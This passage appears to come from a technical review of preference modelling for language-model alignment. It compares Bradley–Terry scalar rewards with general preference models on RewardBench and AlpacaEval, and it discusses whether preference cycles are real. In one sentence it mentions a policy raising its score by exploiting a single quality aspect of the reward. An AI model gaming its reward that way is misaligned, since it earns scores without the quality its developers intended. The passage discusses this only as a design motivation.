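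How researchers train the baseline can matter more than the kind of model. On the original RewardBench with Gemma-2B, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reported 74.85 per cent for Bradley–Terry and 80.33 per cent for a GPM with two coordinates. When *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained both, Bradley–Terry scored 79.76 per cent and the GPM 80.99 per cent, so the gap fell from 5.5 points to 1.2. One possible reason is that the later paper divided every model's score by 0.1 before applying the logistic function, while the loss the earlier paper gives for its Bradley–Terry baseline has no such factor.

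The DSPPO experiments come closest to testing the vector term directly, because they varied its weight. The table shows AlpacaEval results after three rounds with the 8B preference model.

| c | Scalar weight in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Vector weight in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66% |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.62% |
| 1 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90% |
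| 2 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15% |

The best setting gives the vector term less than half its normal weight in every round. At c = 2, the vector term has the wrong sign throughout, so training favours the reverse of every learned cycle, yet the win rate is only half a point lower than with both terms at full weight. This suggests that the scalar term produces most of the gain, although the scalar weights also differ between these settings. At c = −1, the first round uses only the vector term and later rounds rely mainly on it, and the win rate still rises above the untrained policy's 33.13 per cent. This would be expected if the vector term also contained part of the ranking, as its non-zero average indicates.

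Response length makes earlier results harder to interpret. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that three rounds of SPPO with a 2B GPM gave a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 45.6 per cent, against 42.1 per cent with Bradley–Terry. But the GPM-trained policy wrote longer responses, and its length-corrected win rate was lower, at 36.1 per cent against 40.0 per cent.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They used a GPM with three pairs of coordinates and kept the three scores separate. For each pair of coordinates, they averaged a response's scores against the other sampled responses and put the averages on a common scale. They then combined the three results. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 56.5 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for a similar reinforcement learning method with a Bradley–Terry reward.

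Umer and colleagues attribute the gain to balancing several aspects of quality, which makes it harder for a policy to raise its score by exploiting one of them. Their method still gives each response a single number in each update. If the sampled responses were rock, paper and scissors, 120° apart, each response's average would be zero and the policy would not change. In their comparison, GPMs of the same size did worse than Bradley–Terry when paired with SPPO or GPO, although those GPMs could also represent cycles.

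### When a scalar is enough

A scalar reward is practical because it is simple. One number per response is enough to rank any set of responses, and DPO and IPO don't need a separate preference model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss.

When each pair has only a few votes, some cycles arise by accident. A scalar reward also can't fit these cycles and has to average them out, while a GPM with enough coordinates can memorise them. This is a real risk because the measured cycle rates are low and partly due to noise.

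Ignoring even a genuine cycle may do little harm. In the uneven cycle with β = 0.1, always answering C beats the policy from one round of IPO 56 per cent of the time and the equilibrium policy 53 per cent of the time. Representing the cycle therefore gains three percentage points against the most damaging opponent. The gain is larger without a KL penalty, because C wins 60 per cent of the time against a policy that always answers A but only 50 per cent against the equilibrium mixture.

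The main reply, from Raheja and Pochhi, is that cycles arise when people judge different pairs by different attributes, so more votes would not remove them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* gives an example with three UltraFeedback responses about the history of an arts centre in Mississippi. A might beat B because it is more accurate, B might beat C because C describes a different institution, and C might beat A because it is more thorough. The paper presents this as a cycle without a change of criteria, but the reason changes at each step. The paper also reports no votes on the pairs. If we add up UltraFeedback's four ratings for each response, the order is C, A, B, with no cycle.

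The stronger argument for a GPM may be that preferences are often not additive, even when they are transitive. Vectors can represent these preferences with almost the same amount of computation as a scalar, and the prediction for a pair then need not depend on which other pairs were in the training data. Testing whether this helps would require several votes on every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt, and a scalar baseline of equal capacity. With only one labelled pair per prompt, a scalar reward can fit every label, so there is no reason in the data to prefer the more flexible model.
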